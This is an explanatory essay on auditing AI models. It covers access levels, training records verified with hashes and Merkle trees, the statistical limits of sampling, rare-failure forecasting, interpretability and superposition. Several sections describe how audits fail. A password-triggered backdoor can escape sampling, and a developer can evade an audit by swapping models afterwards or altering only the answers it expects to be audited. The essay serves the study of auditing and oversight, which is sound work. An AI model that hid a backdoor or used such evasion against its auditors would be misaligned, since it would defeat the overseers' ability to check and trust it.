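# Auditing Opaque AI Models at Scale, and Training Them So That They Can Be Audited

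## What an audit of an AI model is, and what the auditor can see

In an audit of an AI model, an outside auditor checks claims about the model or about its developer, the organisation that trained it. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Such a model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. A training program adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, so a person who reads the model's program line by line learns rather little about how the finished model will act.

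Other industries have used audits for decades. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of American cars, which one federal agency tests against safety rules, while another checks the fuel economy that manufacturers advertise. The paper sorts auditors by their relationship to the audited organisation. An internal auditor works there, an external auditor is an independent party under contract to it, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit, has no contract with it. Internal audits can be careful, but they are not audits in the sense given above, because outsiders have to trust the organisation's own account of them.

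### Made as declared, and fit to use

An auditor can ask whether a model was made the way the developer says and, separately, whether it behaves acceptably.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between verification, which is confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which is measuring or characterising a system's properties. It also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to label how much confidence an audit deserves. Its distinction does not quite match the earlier one. If a developer claims that its model refuses 99 of every 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, the auditor verifies the claim by evaluating the model. Claims about how the model was made are harder to check, because the finished weights contain no legible record of which data and code were used or how many rounds of adjustment the model went through.

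*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the problem of checking what a model was trained on. A developer trains on a dataset $D^*$, obtains the weights $W^*$, and tells the auditor that it used a dataset $D$. A valid checking procedure accepts an honest account with high probability, and rejects with high probability any account with $D \neq D^*$ that a dishonest developer could feasibly construct. Choi and colleagues concede that a check that uses much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a $D$ that differs from $D^*$ in only a few items. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) aims to make the auditor confident that the weights came from the stated inputs "with no undeclared updates". This extra condition is needed because a developer could use every file on its list and then train a little more on something else.

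A model can pass an audit of its training history and still fail an audit of its behaviour. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) makes the general point about software that decides loans, visas and tax audits. It uses "procedural regularity" to mean that decisions follow an announced set of rules, applied consistently in each case, and warns that this does not make the rules good policy. For example, a developer could truthfully declare a dataset full of forum posts that teach fraud and train on exactly that dataset, and the model might still be harmful. Conversely, a developer could add an undeclared batch of harmless poems, which would make the declaration false without changing anything a user would care about.

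To interpret a test of a model's behaviour, an auditor often needs to know how the model was trained. A score of 90% on a published exam is better evidence of ability if the developer kept the exam questions out of the training data. The auditor also needs to know whether users get the model that was audited. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) notes that an auditor may rightly certify one model while the developer serves its users a different one.

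### Kinds of access

What an auditor can find out depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) sets out the categories of access that most later work uses.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. This lets the auditor answer a question like "does the model explain how to break into this kind of server when a user asks in any of these 500 ways?" but not "does some phrase that nobody has tried make the model do it?", because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. They add that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer followed good practice, but that an output the auditor has drawn from the system is definite evidence about that system, whereas evidence from other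 kinds of access is less conclusive. Researchers disagree about how adequate black-box access is for a serious audit.

White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes on its way from input to output) and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means to train it further on a small set of examples. To test whether a model that refuses dangerous requests still has the skill to carry them out, an auditor can fine-tune a copy on a few examples in which the model complies, and see whether the skill comes back. But an auditor with the weights alone cannot tell whether the developer bought a database it trained on or copied it illegally, because the text is identical either way and the weights could be too.

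Outside-the-box access lets an auditor see the data, code, documents and internal test results from the model's development. The auditor can use these to determine whether the developer's own staff found a fault that the published summary leaves out, but has to run the finished model to learn how it answers a given prompt. The auditor also has to rely on the developer to supply the material, and Choi and colleagues start from the worry that a developer could falsify the training data it reports.

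Casper and colleagues also describe grey-box access, in which the auditor sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. In the form closest to white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it separately, as "outside-the-box" access. The narrower definition of white-box access is more useful for separating the two audit questions, because it keeps the model separate from how it was made.

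### Three reasons a model can be opaque

People call AI models opaque, or "black boxes", for different reasons, and the remedies differ too. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or a state hides its system. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code and would learn nothing from seeing it published. The third is the scale and nature of machine learning, which produces decision rules that do not match the way people reason, so a model can remain opaque even when every number in it is visible.

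A training record is the evidence a developer keeps about a training run for a later audit. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what this evidence can include: dataset versions and how the developer sampled from them, training scripts, software libraries, settings such as batch size and random seeds, the type of chip, and logs with their start and end times.

A training record can remove one of Burrell's three kinds of opacity, secrecy. Kroll and colleagues consider full publication undesirable where trade secrets or private data are involved, but the developer can show the record to an auditor alone. The record does not help with lack of expertise, and can make that problem worse, because the record of a large run is enormous and takes specialists to read. It also does not remove the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. It can show every step that produced the weights, and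 each step is ordinary arithmetic, but a complete list of the steps does not explain why the model gives the answers it gives. At most, the record supplies data for other methods, such as those that try to trace an output back to particular training examples.

### How a training step works

Training repeats a short procedure many times. The program draws a batch, a set of passages from the training data. At each position in each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a piece of a word). The program then computes the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model did. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over the batch. A probability of 0.5 on the right word gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.0.

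The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. To lower the loss, the update subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small step size (the "learning rate"). For example, if a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. One update from one batch is called a training step.

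In real training programs, the optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into updates, keeps running averages of earlier gradients. These averages are called the optimizer state. Suppose a weight is 0.5, its gradient on the current batch is 2, and the optimizer subtracts 0.01 times an average made of nine tenths of the old average and one tenth of the new gradient. If the old average is 2, the new average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, and the weight falls to 0.48. If the old average is −1, the new average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7, and the weight rises to 0.507. The starting weight and the batch are the same in both cases, so an auditor also needs the optimizer state to work out the update.

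Liu and Sharma therefore write a training step as a function of three things, the weights $\theta_i$, the optimizer state $s_i$ and the data batch $d_i$:

$$f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i) = (\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1})$$

A training run is a chain of such steps, each starting from the result of the one before. A model was "trained as declared" if the chain starts from the declared weights and optimizer state, every step applies the declared $f$ to the declared batch, and the chain produces the model that the developer presents. Liu and Sharma count the steps that break the rule, and in an honest run the count is zero.

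Training involves chance in several places: the starting weights are random, the program shuffles the data, and some methods switch off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. Computers generate these random numbers with a formula that expands one starting number, the random seed, into a long stream of random-looking ones. Anyone who has the seed and the formula can regenerate the stream. But a developer who can freely choose the starting weights could cheat. The crudest forgery that Choi and colleagues mention is to claim that training started from the finished weights, which would be compatible with any account of the training data.

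Long training runs can crash, so developers routinely save checkpoints to resume from. Brundage and colleagues define a checkpoint as a snapshot of the model's parameters, which is enough for studying how a skill develops during training. Resuming a run exactly, or re-running part of it as a check, also requires saving the optimizer state and the random seeds, as the example of the weight that ended at either 0.48 or 0.507 shows. Even a complete checkpoint does not guarantee an identical result, because small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can change the weights.

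### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A training record is only useful if the developer cannot rewrite it undetected. The basic tool for detecting changes is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, which *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) uses for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An auditor who receives a file's hash in January can tell in July whether the file has changed. If the auditor can hash the weights in service, the same check shows whether the developer has swapped models since the audit.

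Aguirre and Millet propose that an auditor hash the training data and compare the result with the record. A match shows that this is the data identified in the record, but other evidence is needed to show that the training program ever read it.

A commitment is a published hash that binds its author to content not yet shown. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed document in a safe place. It is binding because the author cannot later produce different content that matches the hash. It should also be hiding, meaning that readers learn nothing about the content from it. A hash of the content alone may not be hiding, because if the content is one of a few likely files, a reader can hash each of them and compare. The usual fix is to hash the content together with a long random number, which the author keeps secret until revealing the content. A developer could commit to its data list and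 random seed this way before training starts, and reveal them to an auditor a year later.

A commitment does not force the developer to open it. The developer can commit to gibberish, or destroy the file and say it is lost. The auditor will then know that something is wrong but not what, and Kroll and his co-authors suggest that an oversight body might assume the worst about the missing content.

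One hash for a whole dataset has a practical drawback: to check it, the auditor needs the whole dataset. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, removes the drawback. Take four data files, $F_1$ to $F_4$, and write $H$ for the hash function:

```
                 root = H(p, q)
                /              \
        p = H(a, b)          q = H(c, d)
         /      \             /      \
   a = H(F1)  b = H(F2)  c = H(F3)  d = H(F4)
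```

The developer publishes only the root. When the auditor later wants to check that the third file was on the list, the developer hands over $F_3$ and two hashes, $d$ and $p$. The auditor computes $c$ from the file, then $q$ from $c$ and $d$, then the root from $p$ and $q$, and compares the result with the published root. If the two match, $F_3$ was third in the tree when the developer published the root, and the auditor has seen nothing of the other three files except hashes. Laurie and colleagues call the two supplied hashes an audit path; IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, uses the term "inclusion proof".

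In *Certificate Transparency*, the program puts a byte with value 0 in front of each file before hashing it, and a byte with value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could cheat by presenting the 64 bytes that make up $c$ and $d$ as a data file, which would pass the check because its hash is $q$.

The audit path proves that a file was on the developer's list, but not that the list was complete. If the developer used a file in training but left it out of the tree, that file has no effect on the root. The path stays short even for very long lists. Each doubling of the number of files adds one hash, so the auditor needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for about a million files and 30 hashes for about a billion. The developer can also add files to the tree later, and can use a similarly short list of hashes, which Laurie and his co-authors call a consistency proof, to show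 that today's tree contains everything in last month's tree, in the same order, with new entries only at the end.

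## Why sampling outputs falls short as inputs and models grow

Sampling fails when the auditor is looking for rare failures, or when the developer may change the model after the audit. The number of possible inputs to a large language model does not by itself make black-box auditing hard, because some properties take the same effort to measure in a huge model as in a tiny one.

### Averages cost the same at any size

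Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a customer-service model answers wrongly. The auditor picks $n$ customer questions at random, grades the model's answers, and takes the share of wrong answers, $\hat p$, as an estimate of the true rate $p$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

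For an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, we set $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives $n = \ln(40)/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,400 questions. The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs or the size of the model. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one.

The guarantee covers only the kind of input the auditor sampled. If customers start asking different questions next month, the estimate may no longer hold.

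In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is enough to audit many properties. For example, random sampling can check whether a lender's approval rates for two groups differ by at most 5 percentage points, because each rate is an average. But a rule that no output in some domain may exceed a given level of harm limits the maximum, and the output for a single input that the auditor never tried can violate it.

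### What a clean test proves

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5n}$ different inputs of $n$ tokens, or $10^{50}$ for ten tokens. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input begins with one particular sequence of three tokens. A uniformly random input begins that way with probability $10^{-15}$, so the 18,400 inputs that were enough to estimate the average would include the trigger with a probability of about 2 in 100 billion. The auditor would report a failure rate of zero, which is accurate to within one percentage point, without having found the trigger.

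Real users don't type random tokens, so sampling from realistic inputs helps an auditor find a trigger that ordinary people use. It doesn't help if the trigger is a password known only to an attacker. The attacker can type the password every time, so the failure rate in the attacker's conversations can be 100%, whatever the rate in the sample.

Even without a trigger, a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ trials with no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

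| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 2,800 | 1 in 930 | 1.1 million |
| 18,400 | 1 in 6,100 | 163,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

The second row matches a real test. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation in which 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model turned up no case of the misconduct the testers were looking for. They also show that tests in which neither of two models fails cannot establish which is more reliable. In their running example, a small open model has to write code that compares two secret passwords without revealing anything about them through the time it takes to run. They fine-tuned the model to do this more reliably, but 2,000 runs each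 of the original and the fine-tuned version typically produce no failures. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that the fine-tuning had helped.

The conclusion to draw from a clean test also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the choice of null hypothesis in a statistical test to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a model complies, 2,800 clean trials do not overturn that presumption. But a developer who has to prove that the failure rate is below one in a million would need about 1,000 times as many trials. The auditor may not be able to run more. Cen and Alur suggest that a cap on queries may be appropriate, because with enough queries anyone could in principle reconstruct the model.

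### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Since 2025, researchers have published several methods for estimating failure rates that are too low to measure by counting failures. These methods record more about each trial than whether the model passed or failed, usually how close it came to failing.

A model's output is partly random, so a query that it refuses nearly every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability, and finds that the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries grow predictably as the set gets larger. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. In the paper's model, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. For example, if one query in 100 has an elicitation probability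 above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$, the exponent has halved. The forecast is then $10^{-2}$ for one query in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000. An auditor could make this forecast from 1,000 queries, none of which produced a harmful answer.

In practice they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the sample. They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from Anthropic's Claude family. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

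A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much better than what the rule of three gives with 900 clean trials. The method has more serious limits. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their sample, and they assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers breaks that assumption. Most of their experiments also read the probabilities of output tokens directly, which requires more than black-box access. A version that only samples outputs also produced accurate forecasts, but it needed at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries.

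Reichherzer and colleagues estimate something narrower: how often a model produces a specified failure on a given prompt. Their method, ALE, is for developers who have fine-tuned a model to suppress a failure and want to know how rare it has become. It compares the model before fine-tuning, $M$, with the model after it, $N$. For each possible next token $u$, it takes the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign, and pushes the model in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning:

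$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\,[\log p_M(u) - \log p_N(u)] - \log Z$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model, $\alpha = 0$ gives the original, and larger values give artificial models that fail more and more often. In the password example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at $\alpha = 4.5$. The logarithm of the failure rate follows a roughly straight line over part of this range. The researchers can get the slope of the line from the token probabilities of the failed runs and extend the line back to the real models. If the slope were 1.6, say, the failure rate at $\alpha = -1$ would be $0.12 \times e^{-1.6 \times 5.5}$, or about 2 in 100,000.

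Of 41 such estimates checked against direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The true rates were as low as about 1 in 100,000, and each batch of estimates needed only about 1,000 graded runs. But nothing guarantees that the line stays straight, and on longer code one estimate was five times too high and another eight times too low. All the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code. The auditor also needs the token probabilities of both versions of the model, so the developer has to cooperate or publish the weights.

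Another approach breaks a rare event into stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with outputs whose probability is between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. It writes this probability as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each level of a score. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine stages that each have a conditional probability of one in ten, which is high enough to measure by sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method. As the model generates text, the method repeatedly shifts sampling effort to the unfinished outputs that look most likely to end in failure. It estimates that likelihood from the model's internal representations, so it needs white-box access.

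All these methods need near misses or some way to make the failure more common. A model that sometimes comes close to giving dangerous instructions provides many near misses, but one with a back door triggered only by an exact password may behave normally on every other input, which would leave no trend to extrapolate.

### Auditing a developer who may change the model

Nothing so far depends on the number of parameters. Model size matters when the auditor does not trust the developer to keep the same model after the audit.

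*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced manipulation-proof estimation as a way to study this problem. A company uses a model $h$ to approve or reject each person in a population $X$, such as loan applicants. The auditor wants to know a property $\mu(h)$. The paper's main example is demographic parity, the difference between the approval rates of two groups. After the audit, the company may replace $h$ with another model, $h'$, that suits it better. Yan and Zhang mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of a company gaming its tests.

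Two assumptions limit what the company can do. First, the auditor knows the hypothesis class $H$, the set of all models the company might use, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Second, the company must be self-consistent, meaning it gives the same answer if the auditor repeats a question from the audit. Otherwise the auditor would notice the switch. So if $S$ is the set of people the auditor asked about, the company can only switch to models in $H$ that agree with $h$ on all of $S$.

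A good audit then has to meet two conditions. Fidelity requires the auditor's estimate to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true $\mu(h)$. The diameter condition requires $\mu$ to differ by less than a set tolerance between any two models in $H$ that agree with the audit's answers. An audit that meets both remains accurate after any switch the company could make without being caught.

Random sampling can meet the fidelity condition and badly fail the diameter condition. For example, a class $H$ might contain every possible pattern of decisions about 200 applicants. The auditor queries the model about 100 of them, chosen at random, finds that it approves 50, and estimates an approval rate of 50%, which is probably close. The company can then switch to a model that gives the same 100 answers but rejects everyone else, making the true rate 25%, or approves everyone else, making it 75%.

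### How the number of queries depends on model size

A large enough random sample does meet the diameter condition if $H$ is finite, and the proof shows where model size comes in. To keep it simple, consider the approval rate of a single group. For any one model, the chance that a random sample of $m$ people gives a rate that is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that the sample is misleading about at least one of the $|H|$ models in the class is at most $|H|$ times as large. To keep that below $\delta$, the auditor needs

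$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

Suppose the sample is accurate for every model in the class. Two models that give the same answers on the sample have the same estimated rate, so their true rates are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and the company gains little by switching between them. Yan and Zhang use this argument to show that on the order of $(1/\varepsilon^2)\ln|H|$ queries are enough.

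A model with $P$ parameters of 16 bits each has at most $2^{16P}$ possible settings, so $\ln|H|$ is at most $16P \ln 2$, or about $11P$. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 55,000 queries per parameter, or 55 trillion queries for a model with a billion parameters.

This is an upper bound, and the true requirement can be far lower. Many different settings of the weights give the same answers to every question, so there are fewer distinct models than settings. If the class is simple, well-chosen questions also do much better than random ones. For example, if an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone whose income is above some threshold, the auditor can ask questions that each halve the range where the threshold could be. Twenty such questions narrow it to within a millionth of the original range, which is enough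 to predict practically all the lender's decisions. Yan and Zhang describe a similar result for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. For some kinds of data, the number of questions grows with the number of features times $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, instead of with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

They also define the best strategy that makes no random choices. But they prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can closely approximate the number of questions this strategy needs. Their practical alternative requires repeatedly fitting models from the class, which would take an enormous amount of computation for a large neural network.

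If the company does not switch models, the model's size hardly affects how many questions the auditor needs. The auditor then only needs fidelity, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random questions for any model class. Yan and Zhang prove that for sufficiently rich classes, no method can do much better in the worst case. But a bigger model gives a dishonest company more room to change the model without contradicting earlier answers.

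### When no strategy beats random sampling

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, looked at the extreme case, in which $H$ contains every possible way of labelling the population. The model's answer about one person then says nothing about its answer for anyone else, so it makes no difference whom the auditor asks about. Only the share of each group that the auditor covers matters. If the auditor asks about a share $s_1$ of one group and $s_0$ of the other, the diameter is exactly

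$$2 - (s_1 + s_0)$$

Demographic parity ranges from −1 to 1, so the largest possible diameter is 2. Querying the model on a tenth of each group reduces the diameter only to 1.8. No strategy beats random sampling, because random sampling can cover any chosen share of each group. The same holds if the auditor doesn't know which model class the company uses, since the auditor then can't rule out any pattern of answers.

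No real model can fit every possible labelling of all inputs, but large models can often fit arbitrary labels on their training data and still do well on new data. Godinot and colleagues prove a similar limit for classes of models with this ability. A dishonest company could train its model to give the auditor's preferred answers on the audit questions and whatever answers the company wants on all other questions.

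To test how this works out in practice, they measured the capacity of different classes by their Rademacher complexity. This involves giving $m$ examples random labels $\sigma_i$, each +1 or −1, and seeing how well the best model in the class can match them:

$$R_m = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\max_{h \in H} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

A class that can fit any random labels scores 1, and a class that does no better than guessing scores 0. They compared this score with manipulability, which they define as the average diameter left after a random audit. They tested 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons (a simple early kind of neural network), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (large collections of small decision trees). The three datasets recorded students' exam results, criminal reoffending and adults' incomes, and each audit covered 10% of the people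 in the dataset.

Manipulability rose with capacity in all three datasets. In the student and income datasets, it came close to the maximum of 2. The effect was weaker in the reoffending data, where no model class scored above 0.2 for capacity. Switching from the most accurate configuration to the most manipulable one, which makes the audit easier to evade, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most cases.

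On the two larger datasets in the same experiments, the configurations that did best on new data had fairly low capacity and were easy to audit. An honest developer who wanted the most accurate model would usually have ended up with one of these rather than a highly manipulable one.

Godinot and colleagues conclude that auditors cannot check the large models now in production more efficiently than by random sampling. Their theorems support this for models that can fit nearly anything, but their experiments tested only yes-or-no classifiers on tabular data, with at most 22,268 rows per dataset. Language models write text, and a property such as "does not help with cyberattacks" is not a difference between two approval rates. The limit on auditing very flexible models probably applies to language models too, but the numbers from these experiments may not.

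The problem also depends on the developer being able to swap models after the audit. If the auditor can match the deployed model to a hash published beforehand, only one model remains possible. The diameter is then zero, and the term that grows with the number of parameters disappears.

### Developers who change their answers during the audit

A fixed model does not help if the developer alters the answers it sends to the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few answers the developer must change. Suppose an auditor asks about 400 people, 200 from each group, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point more than the rule allows. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so changing two answers is enough to pass. The paper also cites a 2025 Reuters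 investigation, which found that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and had deleted the advertisements those searches would find.

The paper proposes hiding from the developer which answers will be audited. The developer answers a larger set of questions, say 2,000, and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them with private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones. The developer can no longer concentrate its changes on the audited answers. By the paper's formula, it could pass with 95% probability by changing 220 of the 2,000 answers, or 11% instead of 0.5%.

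The extra changes make cheating easier to catch. Suppose the auditor knows the model's true answers to five of the questions, and the developer has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one. The chance of catching the developer then rises from about 2% to about 37%. In the researchers' experiments with real data, the improvement was smaller, often about a factor of two. The formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but a developer might need fewer.

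In another design, from *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), the auditor submits data on one person from each protected group at a time and never sees the model's prediction for any individual. This makes it harder for the auditor to copy the model, and the risk of copying is one reason for capping queries.

### Many possible behaviours can still be easy to audit

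*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) shows that a larger set of possible models does not always make an audit harder, though the results on manipulation might suggest that it does. The paper compares two artificial problems in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) by trying to earn rewards. Many policies may earn the same reward and still behave differently, and the auditor has to find out which one the developer has deployed. The auditor can name any situation and see what the policy does there.

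In the hard problem, the program enters one of $M$ corridors at random, and every policy earns the same reward. Each of the $M$ possible policies behaves unusually only in its own corridor, so asking about a corridor confirms or rules out a single policy. After $n$ questions, the auditor's chance of naming the right policy is at most $(n+1)/M$. With 1,024 policies, it takes 921 questions to reach 90%. Shihab and colleagues measure the size of the set of policies in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable policies. This set is only 10 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of questions, so they call the problem exponentially hard.

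Sampling becomes even less practical if the policy acts partly at random and the auditor sees only one action at a time. Suppose a policy normally picks each of two actions half the time, but in the unusual corridor picks one of them 58% of the time. With 1,024 corridors, the auditor needs on the order of 160,000 observations to tell whether an unusual corridor exists. If the policy picks that action only 52% of the time there, the auditor needs about 2.6 million.

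The easy problem is a square grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, in which the policy has to take a shortest path from one corner to the opposite one. An 8-by-8 grid has 3,432 shortest paths, and a 100-by-100 grid has about $10^{58}$. But the auditor can identify the policy's path by asking for its move at the starting corner, then at the square that move leads to, and so on to the end. This takes $2N-2$ questions, which is 14 for the small grid and 198 for the large one. Exactly half of the shortest paths begin by going right, so the first answer eliminates half of the candidates.

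An audit is hard when there are many possible behaviours and each answer provides little information about the rest. If a language model flatters its users, this will probably show up in a large share of its conversations, and a modest sample will find it. The same sample is likely to miss a back door that responds to a single phrase, because answers to prompts without that phrase reveal little about it.

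Shihab and colleagues also prove that training could reduce the number of possible behaviours before an audit. The developer would choose a trusted reference policy and penalise the program during training for departing from it. In a 6-by-6 grid with 252 equally good paths, a small penalty left 16 candidates, and a penalty five times as large left only the reference path. The auditor then has almost nothing to search, but someone must first establish that the reference policy is safe. For large systems, the developer would also need a reliable way to measure how far a policy departs from it.

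## Whether larger models are harder to understand from the inside

Some part of a network with a back door has to detect the password that triggers it, so an auditor with white-box access might be able to find that part and work out the password without guessing. This would avoid the limits of sampling, because the mechanism is in the weights whether or not anyone has typed the password. Researchers call the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as dividing a network into parts, working out what each part does, and testing the result. The paper sets a demanding standard, under which someone who understands a network can predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs.

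Nobody can do this for a large language model yet. The work grows with model size by some measures but not by others.

### More features than neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, called its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the list, scaled by that activation.

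A feature is a property of the text that the model represents internally, such as "this sentence is in French" or "this code contains a bug". Auditing would be easiest if each neuron represented one feature, but early researchers found many neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

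The usual explanation is superposition. On this account, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a model has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the sums for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer correctly gets 1 for the first feature and 0 for the others. If the second and third features are both present, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the sums for those two features are only 0.5 each instead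 of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as features rarely occur together. But neither neuron means much by itself. The first neuron, for example, is positive for one feature and negative for both of the others.

Activation spaces with more dimensions have room for many more features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, so a model could fit far more than 4,096 features with little interference. An auditor would have to find the features' directions without knowing how many there are.

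Singh (2026) conjectures in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that superposition is more severe in larger models, but this is not a measured trend. A larger model has more neurons and more features to store, so the number of features per neuron could go up or down. Cammarata now doubts that superposition explains the puzzling neurons at all. Cammarata found the neurons broadly legible at every size in versions of the image model InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller versions used coarser features, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the hypothesis, but it comes from image models and depends on one researcher's judgement of which neurons are legible.

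### How the number of possible circuits grows

A circuit is a group of heads and neurons that together carry out a task. One well-known circuit continues repeated text. When "Ada Lovelace" first appears, one head marks "Lovelace" as the word that follows "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a head in a later layer finds that mark and copies "Lovelace".

Information only flows from earlier layers to later ones, so two heads can work together in this way only if they are in different layers. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, the number of such pairs is

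$$\binom{L}{2} H^2$$

A model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads has 66 × 144 = 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 3,160 × 4,096, or about 12.9 million. The larger model has about 36 times as many heads and about 1,360 times as many pairs. The number of three-head chains rises from 380,160 to about 21.5 billion.

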